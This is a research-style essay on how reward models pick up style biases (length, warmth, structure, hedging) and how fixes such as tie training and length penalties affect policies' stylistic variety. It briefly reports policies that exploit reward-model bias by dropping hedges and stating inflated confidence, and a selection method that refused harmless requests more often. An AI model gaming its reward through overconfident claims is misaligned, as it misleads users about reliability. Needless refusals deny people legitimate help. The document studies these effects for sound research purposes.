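Liu and colleagues use an extreme case to prove that preference data alone sometimes can't show which features are spurious. Suppose that the log-odds of an annotator choosing one answer over another are $wS + vA$, where $S$ is how much more thorough that answer is and $A$ is how much more it uses numbered steps. If thorough answers always have steps and others never do, $S$ equals $A$ in every pair and only the sum $w+v$ affects the predictions. An annotator who cares only about thoroughness and one who cares only about steps then make the same choices, however many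 pairs they label.

Real features are rarely so closely linked. With enough variety in the pairs, a developer can estimate how much the steps and the thoroughness each influenced annotators. The estimate doesn't show whether the steps should have influenced them.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about an answer's true reward once the prompt and all the other features on their list are known. Applying this definition requires the true reward, but preference data contain only people's choices. Many different reward functions can explain the same choices, and a larger sample does not narrow them down to one.

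Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious also depends on which other features are listed. If the list includes length but not completeness, length helps predict the true reward and counts as relevant. If completeness is added, length may become spurious even though the answers haven't changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition may classify such features as relevant, and note that finer distinctions need stronger assumptions, such as experiments or trusted labels. They conclude that anyone who chooses to remove a feature is declaring it spurious, whether or not the data could have shown that it is.

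*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a model can, under certain conditions, recover the non-spurious factors behind people's preferences. One version of the proof requires a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the spurious variables. Someone has to choose that measurement, and choosing word count, for example, amounts to deciding that length is spurious. The other version relies instead on assumptions about how the data arose. Both versions are useful to a developer who has already decided which features are spurious, because removing a named feature without losing other information is a hard technical problem, but neither can show that the decision was right.

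Experiments such as Prinz-Weiß and König's randomised trial of headings can inform the decision. A similar trial of the two biopsy answers could measure how well patients remembered the prognosis and how distressed they were a week later. But if one version did better on memory and the other on distress, someone would still have to decide how much each outcome counts.

### Judges who are swayed by style

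Whoever decides that two answers are equally good may also be influenced by their style. Suppose hurried annotators label the ordinary pairs and a more careful judge identifies the ties. The judge is right more often than the annotators but shares their bias toward warmth, and adds half a point to any answer with a warm tone. If the judge rates a warm answer and a neutral one as equal, the warm one is actually half a point worse.

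Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its quality plus a bonus $b$ for warmth. On one of these false ties, the warm answer gains $b$ and loses 0.5, so the margin is $b - 0.5$. Training on ties pushes the margin towards zero, and so pushes $b$ towards 0.5, which is the judge's own bias. This would be a large improvement if the hurried annotators' votes had produced a bonus of 1.5, but would introduce a bias if the bonus had been zero.

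Supporters of tie training accept this limit. They propose ties to stop a model from relying on spurious features when the judgements it learns from are sound, not to correct the judgements themselves. If the careful judge is the best one available, ties can bring the model closer to that judge but can't make it better than the judge.

They also reply that ties need not be exact, since nearly equal answers work almost as well. This deals well with random errors, which favour the warm version in some pairs and the plain one in others, but less well with a judge who always errs in favour of the same style. The hotel experiment supports using near-ties, but its researchers set each hotel's quality themselves, so no judge's taste could affect which pairs counted as equal.

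Random labels for close pairs at least keep the judge's taste from deciding the winner. Asking the judge to pick the slightly better answer, and training on that choice, would probably be worse. Half a point for warmth is often enough to decide a close pair, so warm answers would win most of the time and training would reward warmth.

If a biased judge has to approve each pair, its bias affects which rewrites are kept, even though rewrites seem to depend less on the judge because both versions start from the same content. Suppose the judge scores warm responses half a point too high. When a rewrite adds warmth and loses nothing, the judge scores it above the original and rejects the pair as unequal. When the rewrite also drops a caveat worth half a point, the scores match and the pair passes, so the check selects the faulty rewrites.

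A safer check is to list the claims that appear in only one version. Tone affects this check much less, and an oncologist could use it to confirm that the two biopsy answers contain the same medical facts. Patients are better placed to judge whether the answers are equally good for them.

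## What indifference to style does to a model's writing

Under ideal training, a policy trained with a style-invariant reward model keeps the stylistic variety of its reference model, because the reward doesn't favor any style. The worry that such a policy will write everything the same way therefore doesn't hold in the ideal case, but training also no longer teaches the policy which style suits which request. Real training departs from this ideal in ways that can still narrow a model's writing, and attempts to remove one style bias can overcorrect or expose another.

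### The ideal case

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. To see what this does to style, split an answer into its content $c$ and its style $s$, and suppose that the reward depends only on content:

$$\pi^*(c,s \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x,c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

The exponential is the same for every style in which the policy could put a given content, so it cancels when we compare those styles:

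$$\pi^*(s \mid x,c) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x,c)$$

The policy becomes more likely to say things that score well, but it says each of them in the same mix of styles as the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the general rule that two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

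Suppose the reference model uses a structured format, such as numbered steps, in 30% of its answers, and $\beta = 0.5$. A reward model that gives structured answers one extra point multiplies their odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The odds rise from 3:7 to about 22:7, so the policy uses structure 76% of the time. A penalty of one point divides the odds by 7.4.

| Reward for structure | Requests where structure helps | Requests where it does not |
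|---|---|---|
| +1 on every request | 76% | 76% |
| None | 30% | 30% |
| +1 where it helps, −1 where it does not | 76% | 5% |

Of these rewards, the fixed bonus makes writing most uniform. If $\beta$ falls to 0.1, the bonus raises structure above 99.9% on every request, while the indifferent reward still leaves it at 30%. Only the context-sensitive reward teaches the policy to write recipes and letters of condolence differently.

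The reference model may already do that to some extent. If it uses structure in 55% of recipes and 5% of letters, an indifferent reward preserves both figures, whereas the fixed bonus raises them to 90% and 28%. A developer who is happy with the reference model's stylistic choices therefore loses little by using an indifferent reward, and could teach style earlier, with example answers, and then leave it alone. But the reward won't help a developer who wants to change those choices. It also won't help the model get better at following explicit instructions about style, such as a request for no lists.

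The overall share of structured answers can still change when training changes their content. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are correct, and it uses structure in 40% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Training that eliminates wrong answers raises the overall share from 30% to 40%, without any reward for structure. A developer who sees more structured answers after training can't conclude from that alone that the reward model favors structure.

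### Where real training departs from the ideal

Training on a reward model that is nearly indifferent to style can still make a model's style uniform. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.001$, which they call a common setting, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one of two otherwise equally likely answers more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. In the egg example, the bonus of 0.10 for numbered steps that remained after tie training would raise the share of structured answers from 30% to only 34% with $\beta = 0.5$, but to above 99.9% with $\beta = 0.01$.

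Repeated rounds of training have a similar effect if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, $k$ such rounds are equivalent to a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Ten rounds with a bonus of 0.10 would therefore raise structure from 30% to 76%, the same as one round with a bonus of 1. An exactly indifferent reward would leave it at 30% after any number of rounds.

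Even with exact indifference, the path that training takes may favour the more common style. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified policy that chooses among a few outcomes and has a separate adjustable parameter for each. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is how far its reward exceeds the policy's average, training without a penalty changes the ratio of two outcomes at the rate

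$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

When two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, because the policy produces it more often. Suppose a policy starts with half of its answers wrong and uses structure in 30% of the correct ones, and correct answers earn the same reward with or without structure. According to this equation, by the time 99% of the answers are correct, only about 7% of the correct ones have structure. The 7% is an illustration rather than a forecast, because all of a language model's answers share the same parameters.

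A penalty for leaving the reference model adds a term to this equation, although Sinha and colleagues say the equation holds even with the penalty. They later describe the penalty as opposing the collapse, which is more accurate. With the penalty, the optimum is again the one derived above, so the drift towards plain answers should eventually reverse. Whether it reverses within a real training run depends on $\beta$ and the length of the run.

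The usual penalty also does little to protect a minority style. It is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over the answers the policy writes. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use it. If the policy stops using structure entirely, the penalty is only $\beta\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.18 points with $\beta = 0.5$, because the average leaves out the structured answers the policy no longer writes. *ARMOR* (2026) found this asymmetry in practice. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but the divergence in the other direction, which is large when a policy has stopped doing things the reference model does, fell much more slowly.

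The ideal result also assumes that the language model can represent the optimal policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the model can't and $\beta$ is small, training tends to concentrate on a narrow set of answers that reliably earn the reward.

Some researchers have proposed rewards that preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that all good answers become equally likely. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, which also makes equally rewarded outcomes equally likely. This helps in finding different solutions to a problem, but readers need a model's style to vary from one request to the next, and have much less use for variation among answers to the same request. If a developer treated the two formats as equally good outcomes, half of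 all condolence letters would have numbered steps.

### How much variety survives training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from each stage. They had 13 versions write 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks from summaries to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In two of the model lines, the base model, which has only learned to predict text, goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. In another, the base model goes straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

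| Models | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reason before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answer directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came during fine-tuning, before any preference data or reward was involved. The Think models had learned from the answers of only two other models, which probably explains why they lost so much at that stage. The reference model has usually been fine-tuned already, so a policy that preserves its variety may be preserving only the little that remains.

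These figures measure meaning more than style. The variety of wording stayed level or increased overall, even as the answers converged in meaning. On a story-writing task, the Think models' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But reinforcement learning made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. That stage used rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, and had no KL penalty. A reward for correctness is close to a reward that ignores style, so this result fits Sinha and colleagues' account, in which a common style displaces a rare one even though it receives no more reward. However, wording is only one part of style, and the study did not test that explanation.

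A model can also keep its variety without writing better. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of that variety, and their stories won more than 97% of comparisons. A reward that provides no training signal about stories leaves both their variety and their faults in place.

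Two related projects measure style more directly. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses a method from linguistics that describes a text by the features that separate registers, such as conversation and academic prose. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports the main results of this work, in which language models continued human texts from many genres. Base models generally matched the style of each genre better than models trained to follow instructions. Base models learn by continuing text, so the task may exaggerate the difference. Neither project separates the effect of the reward model from that of fine-tuning.

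### Reward models that now penalise length

Reward models can also prefer one style over another instead of being indifferent. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 100 solutions, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). They had the same model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. They then compared how often each reward model chose the correct solution over the incorrect one when the correct one was concise and when it was verbose.

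All five models failed, but in different ways. The oldest, based on a language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the concise solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse with the verbose solutions, so a correct answer could lose to a wrong one for being too long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues think this introduced the opposite bias.

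A penalty of this kind affects a policy in the same way as any other fixed style bias. With the earlier numbers, a one-point penalty for structure on every request would leave structure in 5% of answers, including the recipes. A developer who wanted indifference to style would have made the writing more uniform instead.

Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to a reward model when correctness is held fixed, and in particular never to lead it to choose a wrong answer. Longer answers can still score higher on average if they are more often right or more complete. This target is debatable for padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that two-thirds of people preferred the shorter answer when the extra words added nothing, so a reward model that scored a padded but correct solution slightly below a concise one would agree with most readers, though scoring it below a wrong answer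 would be much harder to defend.

To remove the bias, Fein and colleagues take the reward model's internal activity on verbose correct solutions and subtract its average activity on concise ones. The difference gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one. They then remove that direction from the activity $h$ on every new answer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The method reduced the gaps between verbose and concise solutions. On RewardBench 2, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. For one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as it should if the model had been undervaluing long answers. A developer who judged the method by whether it brought the correlation to zero would have considered this rise a failure.

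Other biases were harder to remove. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those language models. Fein and colleagues found this bias too entangled with content for a simple correction. A reward model that is indifferent to length and lists may therefore still push a policy towards one familiar style.

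### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues tested how penalising length affects a policy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting. They then asked each policy trivia questions and had it state how likely its answers were to be right.

| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
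|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy became less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a policy penalized for length can raise its reward in two ways by dropping its hedges. Fein and colleagues found that opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

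That explanation covers only part of the result. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. It isn't clear why a reward for brevity should make a model worse at trivia. Accuracy under the largest penalty is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

The experiment is also an odd test of removing a bias, because there was little bias to remove. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers only from 192 tokens to 204. The reward model's scores rose slightly with length on open-ended prompts, but it is one of those that Fein and colleagues found to undervalue verbose solutions in mathematics. The penalty therefore did more to create a preference for short answers than to make the reward indifferent to length, so the experiment is good evidence about the risks of penalties but weaker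 evidence about the risks of indifference.

Lamparth and colleagues classify what happens when a developer corrects one bias. They compare the policies trained before and after the correction to see whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed.

| Change in true quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
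|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| None | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the length penalty as harmful substitution. They use a separate label for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate the bias, for example on whether people or a language model labelled it. Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because the feature carried useful information. A developer can tell which by applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong.

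The classification counts any change in another spurious feature against the method, even if the change is an improvement. If removing a bonus for length also made a policy less flattering, the result would count as a contaminated success. People who disagree about which features are spurious could also classify the same two policies differently.

A benchmark for reward models can't show which cell a method belongs in, because that also depends on the reference model. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and a developer removes length. In a simplified model with normally distributed features, the policy's average accuracy changes by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and accuracy in the reference model's answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, accuracy falls by one standard deviation if $\rho$ is 0.5 and rises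 by one if $\rho$ is −0.5. The reward model gets the same benchmark score in both cases because the benchmark uses the same answers.

Averages over a benchmark can mislead in another way. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method of length calibration on five reward models. It reduced the average correlation between length and score across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, which compete during training, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. All four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers.

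Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features, and the other thirteen did not isolate the effect on the policy's quality. No work in the survey measured the policy's confidence. The published results are compatible with the methods having failed, but they don't show that the methods did fail.

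### Whether the result applies to tie pairs

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token, however little the reward model already favours length, so a developer who sets it too high creates a preference for short answers. Tie pairs, by contrast, stop having an effect once the two scores are equal, so they should be much less likely to overshoot the way the experiment's penalty probably did.

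Removing a length bias can expose another bias. Suppose half of the reference model's answers contain hedging that makes them longer, and the reward model adds one point for length and subtracts one for sounding unsure. The two biases cancel, so half of the policy's answers are hedged as well. Training the reward model on ties that differ only in length would remove the bonus but leave the penalty for hedging. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of hedged answers would fall to 12%. A one-point length penalty would instead achieve the same result, and a two-point penalty would reduce the share to 2%.

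Ties between answers that differed in both length and hedging would keep the share at 50%, but they would also teach the reward model to ignore how sure an answer sounds. Steyvers and colleagues found that this confidence is useful to readers when it matches the answer's chance of being right.

Lamparth and colleagues' classification applies to tie training because it compares only the policies before and after. Their proof about benchmarks covers methods that edit a reward model's scores directly. They expect the same limit to hold for methods that change the training data, as tie training does, but have not proved it. No published experiment seems to have repeated the test of confidence and accuracy with ties in place of a penalty.

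### Missing measurements

There also seem to be no published measurements of how varied a policy's style is, or how well it follows requests about style, after training with a style-invariant reward model. The closest evidence covers length and refusals. Liu and colleagues, who label pairs of answers written for other prompts as ties, measured no feature of their policy's style except answer length. Srivastava and colleagues reported that a policy trained with Crome gave answers about 4% shorter than one trained with an ordinary reward model. When they used Crome to select the best of several answers, the selected answer was a refusal of a harmless request more often, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

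A fuller test could use existing measures. *Creative Priming* (2026), which compares methods for making a model's answers differ from its usual ones, records answer length, sentence length, the use of lists, and the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of", which carry little information about the topic. One of the methods, DARLING, doubled the use of lists and changed the frequency of those common words the most. These separate counts show that much of DARLING's apparent originality was a change of style, which would otherwise have passed for new content.

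Researchers could train three policies from one reference model, using an ordinary reward, a reward indifferent to style and a context-sensitive reward, then apply the same counts to their responses to requests that call for different styles. If the ideal result holds in practice, the indifferent reward would leave the stylistic differences between recipes and letters about as large as they were in the reference model, and the context-sensitive reward would widen them. If the indifferent reward narrowed them instead, the fear of uniform writing would be justified, even though the theory of the optimum gives no reason for it.
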